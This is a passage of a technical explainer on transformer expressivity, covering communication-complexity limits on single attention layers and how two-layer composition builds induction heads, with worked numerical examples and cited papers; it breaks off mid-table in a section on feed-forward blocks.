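The theorem rules out a layer only when the input is long enough, and for a large layer that can mean a very long input. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has heads of width 128 and a context of 2,048 tokens. For a layer with 96 such heads and 16-bit numbers, Alice only has to send the 128 components of each head's averaged value, since Bob can apply W_O himself. Her message is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits long.

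If each of her tokens is a single bit, the bound applies once she has more tokens than the message has bits, which happens at an input length of about 400,000. The bound is much stronger with a realistic vocabulary. With 50,000 possible tokens, each of hers carries about 15.6 bits, so 12,694 of them carry more bits than the message can hold.

| Alice's tokens | Shortest forbidden input, one head | Shortest forbidden input, 96 heads |
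|---|---|---|
| 2 possible symbols | about 4,100 | about 400,000 |
| 50,000-token vocabulary | about 270 | about 25,000 |

The longer message that allows for rounding roughly triples every length in the table. A single first-layer head of this kind still can't perform the induction task reliably on more than about 800 tokens, well within GPT-3's context. The theorem doesn't rule out all 96 heads together performing the task across that context, but it does rule out the whole layer at 256,000 tokens, which Kolaitis and Sengupta mention as a modern context window.

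The bound is most useful to an analyst studying individual heads. If a first-layer head seems to perform induction on long random sequences, either the measurement is wrong or other components are helping. The bound doesn't apply in the same way to a head in a later layer, because that head's input already combines several tokens. It also assumes the layer is right on every sequence. Ordinary text is far more predictable than Alice's random tokens, and a layer that succeeds on most of it may need to preserve much less information.

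However, a small layer may fail long before the bound applies. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) observe that communication bounds allow the parties to encode their inputs in the cleverest possible way, whereas a head can only exponentiate, multiply and add, which they consider a very poor encoding.

### Composing two functions

Peng and colleagues apply the method to questions that combine two facts. A prompt lists the mothers of n people ("the mother of John is Helen"), then the professions of n people ("Helen is a doctor"), and asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has to compute the answer at the position of "John".

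Their version has three parties. Grace knows the table of mothers, Faye knows the table of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace may send Xavier as much as she likes, so she can simply tell him "Helen". But Faye can't hear this, and she has to describe her table well enough for Xavier to look up anyone. With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ tables, so she needs n log₂ n bits. One layer therefore can't compose functions reliably if

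```
H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n
```

The 96-head layer reaches this limit at about 14,400 people. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate. If the tables are random and Faye's message is R bits too short, the layer answers wrongly with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n). With 20,000 people, Faye needs about 286,000 bits and is about 88,000 short, so at least 10 per cent of the answers are wrong. Strobl and colleagues add that this bound holds only if n is sufficiently large, a condition missing from the original statement.

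The first function matters little in the proof, since Grace's message giving its result isn't counted. Peng and colleagues remark that they really prove that evaluating a single function is hard. After a list of birthplaces, a question such as "where was Einstein born?" is hard for the same reason if the answer must appear at the last token. The name "Einstein" is at an earlier position, so it doesn't affect the last token's query and can't direct a head to the right birthplace.

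If the prompt ended with "Einstein" instead, Faye would know the name and could send just one birthplace. The task could still be hard, because a different division of the input may give a bound. For example, Alice can get all the birthplaces and Bob all the names in the list. Alice then knows who the question is about but not which of her places belongs to him, as in the induction task. When a first attempt at a proof fails, other ways of dividing the tokens are worth trying.

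Peng and colleagues think a short chain of thought, in which the model writes down intermediate results, can plausibly overcome the limit for one composition. But they prove that a single layer needs on the order of √(n/(H·d·p)) generated tokens for long chains of compositions. They acknowledge that their bounds on composition matter only when the tables are large compared with the layer, and that the proof does not extend to several layers.

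### Pairs and triples

A single head can solve some tasks that seem to require many comparisons. In Match2, the input is a list of n numbers, and the output at each position indicates whether the number there and some number in the list sum to a multiple of M. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) prove that a single head can do this with a constant-size embedding for each number, provided that it has feed-forward blocks before and after it.

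One way to build such a head is to represent a number x as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πx/M. The query-key circuit reflects one of the two points before taking the dot product, so the score is proportional to cos(2π(x_i + x_j)/M). This is largest exactly when x_i + x_j is a multiple of M. For M = 10 and a scale of 100, the score between a 3 and a 7 is 100, and the score between a 3 and any other number is at most 80.9. A start-of-text token with a fixed score of 90 can serve as a resting position, which gets most of the attention when there is no match. If this token has value 0 and all the others have value 1, the head's output at the 3 is almost 1 when the list contains a 7 and almost 0 otherwise (at most about 0.01 with a hundred numbers that score 80.9).

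Match3 is the task of deciding, for each number in a list, whether two numbers in the list add up with it to a multiple of M. A single layer can do this only if the number of heads, the embedding dimension or the precision grows like a power of n. The communication problem here is set disjointness, in which Alice and Bob each have k bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in any position. This takes k bits of communication, even if they can send messages back and forth.

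To encode it, put the number 1 at the position that gives the answer. For a 1 at place i, Alice uses the number 2i and Bob uses −2i − 1. For a 0, both use the number 1. Let M be 100, and suppose Alice has 101 and Bob has 011:

| Place | Alice's bit | Alice's number | Bob's bit | Bob's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | −7 |

The triple 1 + 6 − 7 = 0 exists because Alice and Bob both have a 1 in the third place. No other combination gives a multiple of 100. In Match2, the number at the output position determines the partner it needs, so a query computed from that number can match the partner directly. In Match3, the partner for Alice's 6 depends on what Bob has, and no query computed from the number 1 can contain that information.

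Peng and colleagues turned to composition partly because they don't find Match3 a compelling example of what transformers are for. The 2023 paper itself suggests that language rarely requires pure triple matching. It shows that standard transformers can solve versions of Match3 in which the matching numbers are close together or carry clues about one another, and suggests that relating a subject, verb and object may work this way. It conjectures that without such help, even several standard layers can't solve Match3 efficiently. Attention that scores triples of positions can solve it with one head.

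### Averaging chosen items

The width of the queries and keys also limits what a head can compute. In sparse averaging, each token contains a data vector and a list of q positions, and the output at each token is the average of the data vectors at those positions. One head can approximate this if and only if its width is at least roughly proportional to q, ignoring factors that depend on precision. The query already has the right information, since each token contains its own list, but the head needs enough width to give any set of q positions equal scores that are higher than all the others.

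Four keys in a plane already show the problem for q = 2. If the keys are at north, east, south and west, a query that gives north and south equal scores must point due east or due west, or be zero, so north and south never score higher than both east and west. Moving the keys doesn't help, because a query can single out two keys only if they are the ends of one side of the smallest convex polygon around all the keys. Four keys have six pairs, but the polygon has at most four sides. In three dimensions, the corners of a tetrahedron work because an edge joins every pair of corners.

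According to the 2023 paper, the width of the head needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length n, though it may grow polynomially in q and the length of the data vectors. A fully connected network needs a first hidden layer whose width is at least proportional to n times the length of a data vector, and a recurrent network, which reads the tokens one by one, needs a memory of at least order n bits. Attention is therefore well suited to sparse averaging when q is small.

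### What a low-rank query-key circuit costs

In the product H·d·p, extra heads can make up for narrow ones. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025) describes a task for which this takes an extremely large number of extra heads. The input is a set of points on the unit sphere in d dimensions and one further point, and the output is the member of the set closest to that further point. On the unit sphere, the closest point has the largest dot product, so one head can do the task with any number of points if W_QK is a large multiple of the identity matrix and W_OV is the identity.

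This needs a W_QK of rank d, but practical heads have a much lower rank. Amsel and colleagues report that most transformers use ranks between 64 and 128, although embedding dimensions have grown from 512 to as much as 8,192. The scores of a head of rank r depend on only r coordinates of each point. In two dimensions, a head of rank 1 that uses only the horizontal coordinate can't distinguish (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, −0.8), so it can't determine which is closer to (0, 1).

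Other heads can read other coordinates, but adding their outputs is a poor substitute for one comparison that uses all of them. To make the error smaller than a constant divided by d + 1, the number of heads must exceed a constant times

```
2^(d − (r + 1) log₂(2d/r))
```

For d = 64 and r = 8, the exponent is 64 − 9 × 4 = 28, so the formula gives about 268 million, times an unspecified constant. At a fixed error ε in high dimensions, the requirement is milder and grows roughly as (d/r)^(1/ε).

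The bound holds even with only two points to choose between and unlimited precision, so it does not depend on long inputs. It covers rotary encoding and any other rule that computes attention weights from an r-dimensional projection of the points. But it assumes that the layer adds its heads' outputs. Amsel and colleagues show that with a second, nonlinear layer, polynomially many heads are enough for short inputs, though this design may not scale to long ones.

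The experiments used standard multilayer transformers. Full-rank models learned the nearest-point task easily, while low-rank models had difficulty. Models with fewer but wider heads were also more accurate, at the same number of parameters, on a well-known test in which a transformer performs linear regression on examples in its prompt. This second result is evidence that rank can matter on tasks that weren't designed to require it, though regression on synthetic data is quite different from language.

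### Does unlimited precision help?

The communication bounds leave open the possibility that a tiny layer could succeed with very precise numbers. For some tasks it can. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, gives the example of palindromes. Let a_1, a_2, ... be the bits of the first half of a word, and b_1, b_2, ... the bits of the second half read backwards. One head can compute a number proportional to

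```
(a_1 − b_1) + (a_2 − b_2)/10 + (a_3 − b_3)/100 + ...
```

which is zero only for a palindrome. For 110011 the sum is 0, and for 110111 it is −0.01. A small feed-forward block can check for zero, so the dimension stays constant however long the word is. But for a word of 100 bits, the layer has to distinguish 10⁻⁴⁹ from zero. At low precision, the communication argument applies and the dimension has to grow like a power of n.

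INDEX has no such shortcut. Kozachinskiy proves this using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure from learning theory of how flexible a family of yes-or-no rules is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible pattern of answers. In INDEX, each choice of Alice's k bits defines a rule that takes Bob's index and returns the bit at that index. Alice can choose her bits to produce any pattern of answers for the k indices, so the VC dimension is at least k.

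Now suppose a one-layer transformer implements this machine. Alice's tokens affect it only through her H(d + 1) partial sums, which may be arbitrary real numbers. The layer combines these with Bob's sums in a number of arithmetic steps that depends on its size. A theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum bounds the VC dimension of such a calculation by a polynomial in the number of Alice's sums and the number of steps, whatever the precision. A layer that is too small for its input therefore can't reach the VC dimension the machine requires.

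Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, turn this into a general test. They consider every way of dividing the input into settings and inputs, and call the largest resulting VC dimension m. A single layer can perform the task only if the largest of d, H and the size of the feed-forward block is at least some fixed power of m. The test rules out small layers for function composition, for Match3, and for a task in which the input records which researchers have written papers together and the output gives, for each pair, whether they share a co-author. Two layers can compose functions, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues know of no way to solve the co-author task with any constant number of layers.

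Palindromes pass the test because comparing two strings has a VC dimension of only 1. Each setting of Alice's half matches exactly one possible half of Bob's, so no single setting makes the machine accept two different inputs from Bob.

Because the method doesn't limit precision, it has to limit the feed-forward block. Otherwise a head could pack the entire input into the digits of one number, and a large enough block could unpack it and compute anything. The theorems also don't specify the power of m, so they give no figure for a layer such as the 96-head one.

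One bit of precision can determine whether a single layer can do a task. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) prove that one layer can check whether two strings of 2p − 1 bits are equal if it uses fixed-point numbers of p bits, but not if it uses p − 1 bits. In their construction, each value is a single number, and the layer checks half of each string in the numerator of the softmax average and the other half in the denominator. The message argument is consistent with this threshold, since a numerator and a denominator of p − 1 bits each can carry only 2p − 2 bits in total.

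Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that this explains why models lose accuracy under quantisation, which stores their numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. They cite a language model whose average score on a set of language tasks fell from 84.06 to 79.61 per cent when 8-bit numbers replaced full precision. The theorem is only loosely connected to this drop, because the model has many layers and the tasks include judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, which doesn't require comparing them bit by bit. The theorem is better evidence about tasks that need exact matching, such as finding an identification number in a list.

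### When one small layer can look things up

Looking up a value in a table is hard for one layer in some formats and easy in others. Strobl and colleagues compare five ways of presenting the same function from n keys to n values. Suppose f(0) = 2, f(1) = 0 and f(2) = 1, and the last token asks for f(2):

| Layout | Input | Can a small layer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| values only, in order | 2, 0, 1, then 2 | yes |
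| key and value in one token, in order | (0,2), (1,0), (2,1), then 2 | yes |
| key and value in one token, shuffled | (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), then 2 | yes |
| key and value in neighbouring tokens, in order | 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, then 2 | yes |
| key and value in neighbouring tokens, shuffled | 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, then 2 | no |

In the first four layouts, one head with an embedding dimension of 4 and about log n bits of precision is enough. The construction represents keys and values as points on a circle. The source whose key matches the last token gets the highest score, and hard attention gives it a weight of exactly 1. When key and value share a token, the matching is direct. When the keys are in order, the position of a value determines its key, so a position vector can replace the key. The last layout is the only one where the vector at a value contains nothing about its key.

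For that layout, Strobl and colleagues give the values to Alice and the keys to Bob. Alice has to send n log₂ n bits, and with a message of at most 3·H·d·p bits this gives

```
H·d·p ≥ (n log₂ n)/3
```

They also show that a softmax layer with H·d·p of order n log n can do the task, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor. The head in this construction only copies each token into its own coordinate of a vector of length 2n + 2, and a large feed-forward block then looks up the answer. A hard-attention layer, which can't pass on the whole input in this way, fails at any size once n is at least 4. Two layers with one head each and a dimension of 7 are enough.

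With 100 keys, the best trained one-layer models reached nearly 100 per cent in each of the first four layouts, provided they had at least 8 dimensions per key or value and position vectors where the theory requires them. With shuffled neighbours and only 20 keys, the best one-layer model reached 70 per cent and the best two-layer model reached 100 per cent.

The lower bound doesn't explain that failure. For 20 keys, it requires H·d·p to be only about 29, and the best one-layer model's 32 dimensions exceed that even without counting the bits in each number. Strobl and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward blocks may have been too small to use the copied input. Training was probably also a factor. One-layer models with 200 dimensions did no better than chance even with two keys. In the easy layouts, two dimensions per key or value are enough in theory, but the best trained model of that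 size reached only 16 per cent.

Kajitsuka and Sato proved that transformers with a single attention layer can approximate any continuous function on inputs of a fixed length. This is compatible with the impossibility results because the theorem fixes the input length and allows the network to be as large as necessary, while the lower bounds describe how large the network must become as the input grows. For the lookup task, Strobl and colleagues calculate that the general construction would have a size of at least nⁿ, or ten billion for ten keys, whereas their own needs a vector of 22 numbers and a feed-forward block of polynomial size.

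## Building a two-layer solution: how heads feed one another

Two small layers can do the induction task on sequences so long that a single layer would have to be very large. The advantage comes from composition rather than from having more heads in total. In composition, a second-layer head uses the output of a first-layer head to form its queries, keys or values.

### Three kinds of composition

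The path expansion works for two attention-only layers as it did for one. Let the subscripts 1 and 2 mark a head in the first and second layer. The logits are

```
logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t                                 direct path
       + Σ (A_h ⊗ W_U W_OV,h W_E) t                       each head in either layer
       + Σ (A_2 A_1 ⊗ W_U W_OV,2 W_OV,1 W_E) t            each pair of heads
```

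Suppose W_Q, W_K and W_V in every second-layer head map the first layer's output to zero. The last line then disappears, and the attention patterns in both layers depend only on the original embeddings. Two layers of 12 heads would compute exactly what one layer of 24 heads computes, and every limit on a single layer would apply with H = 24.

To see what composition adds, let e_j be the embedding at position j and y_j what a first-layer head writes there. The score in a second-layer head has four parts:

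```
(e_i + y_i)ᵀ W_QK,2 (e_j + y_j) =
    e_iᵀ W_QK,2 e_j + y_iᵀ W_QK,2 e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK,2 y_j + y_iᵀ W_QK,2 y_j
```

| Part of the score | Composition | Matrix that compares tokens |
|---|---|---|
| e_i with e_j | none | W_Eᵀ W_QK,2 W_E |
| y_i with e_j | Q | W_Eᵀ W_OV,1ᵀ W_QK,2 W_E |
| e_i with y_j | K | W_Eᵀ W_QK,2 W_OV,1 W_E |
| y_i with y_j | Q and K | W_Eᵀ W_OV,1ᵀ W_QK,2 W_OV,1 W_E |

In Q-composition, the query contains information that an earlier head moved to the destination position. In K-composition, the key contains information that an earlier head moved to the source position. Both change the scores before the softmax, so they change which positions the second head attends to. The score for a pair of positions can now depend on tokens at other positions, which is impossible in a first-layer head.

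In V-composition, the first head's output enters the value. The second head's pattern stays the same, but it now passes on information that has already moved once:

```
Σ_j (A_2)_ij W_OV,2 Σ_m (A_1)_jm W_OV,1 e_m = Σ_m (A_2 A_1)_im W_OV,2 W_OV,1 e_m
```

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary head with pattern A_2 A_1 and output-value matrix W_OV,2 W_OV,1. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, if two heads each give the previous token a weight of 0.9 and the current token 0.1, their virtual head gives the token two back a weight of 0.81, the previous token 0.18 and the current token 0.01. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already attend two back.

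Virtual heads are also numerous. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues speculate that large models use such pairs for tasks too small to justify a whole head, such as tracking whether a text is in the first or third person. But the pairs all share the weights of the same 144 heads, so training can't adjust each pair independently.

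### An induction head on six tokens

The text "Ann Lee spoke. Ann" has six tokens, including a start-of-text token, and a model should continue it with "Lee". One head in each layer is enough to do this. Let the residual stream have three blocks, called "current", "previous" and "next", each with one coordinate for each of the five tokens in the vocabulary. The embedding puts a 1 at the token's coordinate in the "current" block, and the unembedding reads only the "next" block, so the direct path contributes nothing.

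1. The first-layer head attends to the previous position, whatever the tokens are. Its output-value circuit copies the "current" block of that position into the "previous" block of the destination.
2. The second-layer query-key circuit gives a score of 8 if the destination's "current" token equals the source's "previous" token. It also gives the start token a score of 4, so that the head has a resting position.
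3. The second-layer output-value circuit copies the source's "current" block into the "next" block, multiplied by 10. It maps the start token to zero.

At position 6, the second head has the following scores and weights:

| Position | Current | Previous | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start | 4 | 0.018 |
| 2 | Ann | start | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | Lee | Ann | 8 | 0.981 |
| 4 | spoke | Lee | 0 | 0.0003 |
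| 5 | . | spoke | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | Ann | . | 0 | 0.0003 |

The exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 1, 2981, 1, 1 and 1, which total 3039.6. The logit of "Lee" is 0.981 × 10 = 9.81, and every other logit is below 0.01, so "Lee" has a probability of more than 0.999.

The head has almost no effect when the current token has not occurred before. At position 5, for example, the full stop is new, so no "previous" block matches it. The head gives the start token a weight of 0.93, and no logit rises above 0.17.

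Without a start token, the construction would fail at position 1. The first-layer head has nothing earlier to read, and since its weights must sum to one, it reads position 1 itself. If the token there were "Ann", the head would record "Ann" as its own predecessor, and the second head would find a false match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a positional score that excludes the earliest positions.

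The K-composition matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK,2 W_OV,1 W_E is 8 times the identity in this example, so it matches each token with itself. The output-value matrix W_U W_OV,2 W_E is 10 times the identity, apart from the zero for the start token, so it copies. Neither matrix contains information about which tokens tend to follow one another. The same weights would therefore complete a first name with the right surname even if the two never appeared together in training, as long as they appeared together earlier in the text.

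The same mechanism works with real embeddings, which aren't one-hot. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes it for ordinary vectors. The previous-token head writes W_OV,1 e, a remapped version of the embedding e, and the induction head matches the current token against these remapped vectors instead of a separate block. With 50,000 tokens and heads of width 64, the first head's OV matrix and the second head's QK matrix have rank at most 64, so they can't be multiples of the identity. Matching still works if the right token scores clearly higher than the others. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each can do this without feed-forward blocks.

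### The step a single layer lacks

A single layer can do each part of this job separately, with a previous-token head, a head that finds earlier copies of the current token, and a head that copies the tokens it attends to. But it can't make the key at "Lee" depend on "Ann", because in the first layer that key is W_K applied to the embedding of "Lee" and its position, whatever token comes before.

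Suppose "Ann" and "spoke" swap places, giving "spoke Lee Ann. Ann", so that the right answer is now the full stop. The tokens at positions 3, 5 and 6 are unchanged, so every first-layer head gives "Lee" and the full stop the same scores and values as before. Only positions 2 and 4 can change the layer's answer, although neither contains "Lee" or the full stop. A large enough layer can still combine information from these positions. In the two-layer model, the swap changes the "previous" blocks at positions 3 and 5, and the match moves from "Lee" to the full stop.

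V-composition doesn't avoid this in a decoder. The second head could find the earlier "Ann" by its own token, but a first-layer head would have to copy "Lee" to that position first. The causal mask prevents this because "Ann" is at position 2 and can't read "Lee" at position 3. In a model without the mask, a first-layer head could attend one position ahead, and the virtual head would return the right token.

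### Finding the position by arithmetic

Q-composition offers a different solution if the residual stream contains position vectors. Let position i have the vector (cos i, sin i) as before. At position 6, a first-layer head attends to the earlier "Ann" and copies that token's position vector, (cos 2, sin 2). It has to avoid its own position, which also contains "Ann", by combining a token score with a positional one. The second head rotates the copied vector forward by one radian, which gives (cos 3, sin 3), and uses it as a query. With a scale of 10, the score of position j is 10 cos(j − 3):

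| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −4.2 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | −4.2 | −9.9 |
| Weight | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Lee" gets nearly all the attention again, although its key contains only its position. The information about "Ann" is in the query.

This method has trouble with repeated tokens. If "Ann" had occurred at positions 2 and 4, a head that gave both equal weight would copy the average of their position vectors, which points towards position 3. After the rotation, the second head would attend to position 4, which holds the second "Ann" rather than the token after either one. K-composition handles this case because both successors have matching keys and share the attention.

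The method also cannot work in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied or in models with rotary encoding, because their residual streams contain no position vectors. K-composition is therefore the natural first hypothesis for induction behaviour in a rotary model, but an analyst has to check for both mechanisms in a model with ordinary position embeddings.

### Measuring composition from the weights

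With 12 heads in each of two layers, there are 144 pairs to check for each kind of composition. Elhage and colleagues compare them by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

```
K-composition:  ‖W_QK,2 W_OV,1‖  / (‖W_QK,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)
Q-composition:  ‖W_QK,2ᵀ W_OV,1‖ / (‖W_QK,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)
V-composition:  ‖W_OV,2 W_OV,1‖  / (‖W_OV,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)
```

Each numerator is large if the second head reads from the directions the first head writes to. The denominator removes the effect of the weights' overall size. In the six-token example, W_OV,1 has five entries of 1 and a norm of √5. W_QK,2 has five entries of 8 for matching tokens and five of 4 for the start token, so its norm is √400 = 20. Their product has five entries of 8 and a norm of 8√5, so the K-composition score is 8√5/(20√5) = 0.4. The other two scores are 0 because the second head's query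 and value read only the "current" block, where the first head writes nothing.

A composition score is hard to judge without a baseline. For two randomly oriented matrices in d dimensions, the squared score averages 1/d, so a typical score is about 0.036 when d = 768. Even two heads of width 64 that use exactly the same directions with equal strength would score only 1/8. The possible range therefore depends on the shapes of the matrices. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape, and report that most pairs of heads compose much less than random matrices do.

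The score also leaves out the attention patterns. A pair of heads can have a high K-composition score even if the first head rarely writes anything useful to the positions the second head attends to. The score is best suited to choosing which pairs to study.

### What the 2021 model showed

Elhage and colleagues applied these tools to a small two-layer attention-only model. One first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two back. Several second-layer heads composed with it through their keys. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, these heads often attended to an earlier copy of the next token, for example within names the tokeniser had split.

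The mechanism still works when the previous-token head is imperfect. Suppose the first head in the six-token example gives a weight of 0.8 to the previous token and 0.1 each to the current token and the token two positions back. The score at "Lee" falls from 8 to 6.4, while both copies of "Ann" and the word "spoke" each get a score of 0.8. "Lee" still receives 0.91 of the attention.

Ordinary text provides weak evidence for the mechanism, because a head might be relying on learned statistics about which words go together. The researchers therefore drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. Statistics learned in training could not have produced this pattern on random tokens, so the test rules out the possibility that the heads were merely applying a large table of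 skip-trigrams.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the same test to define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current or recent tokens, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. This definition concerns only behaviour, so a head that uses position arithmetic would also qualify.

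Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism itself by examining eigenvalues. If a head matches the current token with the token before the source, its K-composition matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues. If the head copies, its output-value matrix should too. They plotted each head by how positive the two sets of eigenvalues were, and the induction heads all lay in the extreme corner where both were positive.

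These heads were noticed because of their high composition scores, but a high score does not guarantee positive eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues provide further evidence. The composition score is computed from norms, which do not depend on sign. Reversing the sign of W_K would leave the score unchanged but make every positive eigenvalue of the K-composition matrix negative, and the head would then avoid matching tokens instead of attending to them. The eigenvalues are still an imperfect test of copying and matching.

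The researchers also measured how much virtual heads mattered. They first recorded all the attention patterns and kept them fixed in every later run:

1. Run the model with no head outputs in the residual stream, but save what each head would have written. The loss in this run comes from the direct path alone.
2. Run it again with those saved outputs in the residual stream. This adds the effect of each head reading the original embeddings. Save the new outputs, which now include V-composition.
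3. Run it with the new outputs. In a two-layer model, this restores the virtual heads and hence the full model.

The virtual heads contributed the drop in loss between the second and third runs, which was small. Most of the benefit from attention came from the second-layer heads acting individually.

The first layer still matters despite this result. The recorded patterns already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition, so an induction head keeps the benefit of its previous-token head even in runs where that head writes nothing. In the six-token example, the previous-token head has no direct effect on the logits, but the model fails without it.

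Gradients can also understate its role. When "Lee" has a weight of 0.981, a small increase of δ in its score raises the weight by only 0.981 × 0.019 × δ, or about 0.019δ. A method that measures importance by gradients would then assign little credit to the key, and so to the earlier "Ann" that makes the key match. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest induction heads as a test case for such methods.

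### A mistake in the composition figure

The original figure seemed to show that a single first-layer head accounted for all the significant composition in this model, and only through K-composition. The figure was wrong because of a bug: the software had used the eigenvalue shortcut for factored matrices on norms as well. For K-composition, it calculated the second of these quantities, or a similar one, instead of the first:

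```
intended:    ‖W_Q,2ᵀ W_K,2 W_O,1 W_V,1‖
calculated:  ‖W_K,2 W_O,1 W_V,1 W_Q,2ᵀ‖
```

The second quantity is large when the induction head builds its query from the same directions of the residual stream that the previous-token head copies. An induction head needs this overlap to compare the current token with a copied one. The faulty figure therefore highlighted induction heads and filtered out most other composition.

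In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the picture of each head using only a single previous token no longer holds. Olah has since said that the team misunderstood the induction heads in this model because of the bug. They had chosen the model as the simplest case of composition they could find, not as a typical example. The tests on random tokens did not use the faulty calculation, so they still support the claim that these heads perform induction.

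### Matching more than one token

An induction head that matches only "Lee" can't distinguish "Ann Lee" from "Sue Lee". For a head to match two tokens, the query must contain the destination token and the one before it, and the key must contain the two tokens before the source. Matching the older token requires both Q- and K-composition. One first-layer head supplies the previous token at the destination, and another supplies the token two back at the source. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some two-layer models develop heads that attend further back than the previous token for this purpose.

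D'Angelo and colleagues construct such a head for a prefix of any length k. The first layer has k heads, which copy the tokens from one to k positions back into separate blocks. The second-layer query-key matrix compares each block with its counterpart shifted by one position, and adds a score β_r for a match at distance r:

```
score of source j = Σ_r β_r · [token at i − r + 1 equals token at j − r]
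```

Suppose the text ends in "Ann Lee". Earlier, "spoke" followed "Ann Lee" once, and "laughed" followed "Sue Lee" three times. If both β values are 2, the full match scores 4 and each partial match scores 2. Ignoring other tokens, "spoke" gets 54.6/(54.6 + 3 × 7.39) = 0.71 of the attention, and "laughed" gets 0.29. With β values of 5, "spoke" gets 0.98. Larger values make the head attend almost only to exact matches, while smaller ones let it use similar contexts when exact matches are rare. Statisticians used a comparable method, smoothing, in language models long before transformers.

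A start token can do another kind of smoothing. Its value was zero in the six-token example, but D'Angelo and colleagues give it a value that spreads evenly over the vocabulary. With five possible tokens, giving the start token the weight of five exact matches has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation of each token. If "spoke" followed the current prefix all three times it appeared earlier, the head gives "spoke" a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 5) = 0.5 and each of the other four tokens 0.125.

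The trained models in the experiments used the same circuit. Each sequence was drawn from a vocabulary of five tokens and had its own random rules for how the next token depended on the previous two. First-layer heads learned to copy from one and two positions back, and a second-layer head attended according to how many tokens matched. A standard two-layer transformer with layer normalisation and a feed-forward block did this too. When contexts with the same most recent token tended to have similar continuations, the models learned a larger β for that token than for the older one. A constructed model in which only these two β values were trained predicted about as well as the fully trained models. This is good evidence for the mechanism on short, synthetic sequences, but prefixes in natural text are much more varied.

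*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that one head in each layer is enough for any k, using layer normalisation and a feed-forward block between the two layers. Earlier constructions for general k used either k heads in the first layer or a third attention layer. The single first-layer head stores a whole prefix as a weighted average in which each token has three times the weight of the one after it. For k = 2, a position after "Ann Lee" stores 0.75 Ann + 0.25 Lee, and a position after "Lee Ann" stores the reverse. After normalisation, the dot product of two identical prefixes is 1, while the dot product of these two is 0.6, so the second head can tell them apart.

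The destination still needs an average that includes its own token, because it has to compare the last two tokens of the text with the two before each source. The feed-forward block computes this from the existing average. The oldest token has more weight than all the others combined, so a threshold can identify it. The block then subtracts that token, adds the current one and rescales the result. The embedding dimension is 6S + 3 for a vocabulary of S tokens, regardless of k. This construction avoids extra heads, but it requires a nonlinear step and bits of precision that grow at least in proportion to k.

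The same paper proves that gradient descent can find the one-token version. In the proof, gradient descent trains only the first layer's positional scores and then a single scale for the second layer's attention, with everything else already in place. The proof doesn't establish that ordinary training finds the solution for longer prefixes, although a model trained on sequences with k = 3 learned attention patterns close to the predicted ones.

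All these heads look for matches at distances fixed in the weights. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies sequences in which the next token depends on a single earlier token, at a distance that varies between sequences. The model must infer this distance from the text before it can attend to the right token. In the experiments, attention-only models with two layers failed at this, while those with three succeeded. In the paper's construction, the first layer calculates how well each distance explains each token, the second averages these results over the text, and the third attends at the distance with the best average.

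## Choosing what to add: more layers, feed-forward blocks or three-way attention

What to add to a single attention layer depends on why it fails at the task. A feed-forward block can combine facts that the heads have already brought to one position, but it cannot fetch more from other positions. A second attention layer can use a fact found by the first layer to find the next one. For tasks that compare three tokens at once, researchers have changed the attention score itself.

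### Combining facts after attention

Suppose the input is nine bits and a question mark, and the answer is the XOR of the bits at positions 2 and 5. Both positions are known in advance, so one head can attend to position 2 and another to position 5. With a score of 10 for the chosen position and 0 for the other nine, the chosen bit gets a weight of 0.9996. The first head writes its bit to a coordinate a at the question mark, and the second writes to a coordinate b. A feed-forward block with two hidden units then computes XOR:

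```
h_1 = ReLU(a + b)      h_2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)      output = h_1 − 2·h_2
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Bits | a + b | h_1 | h_2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
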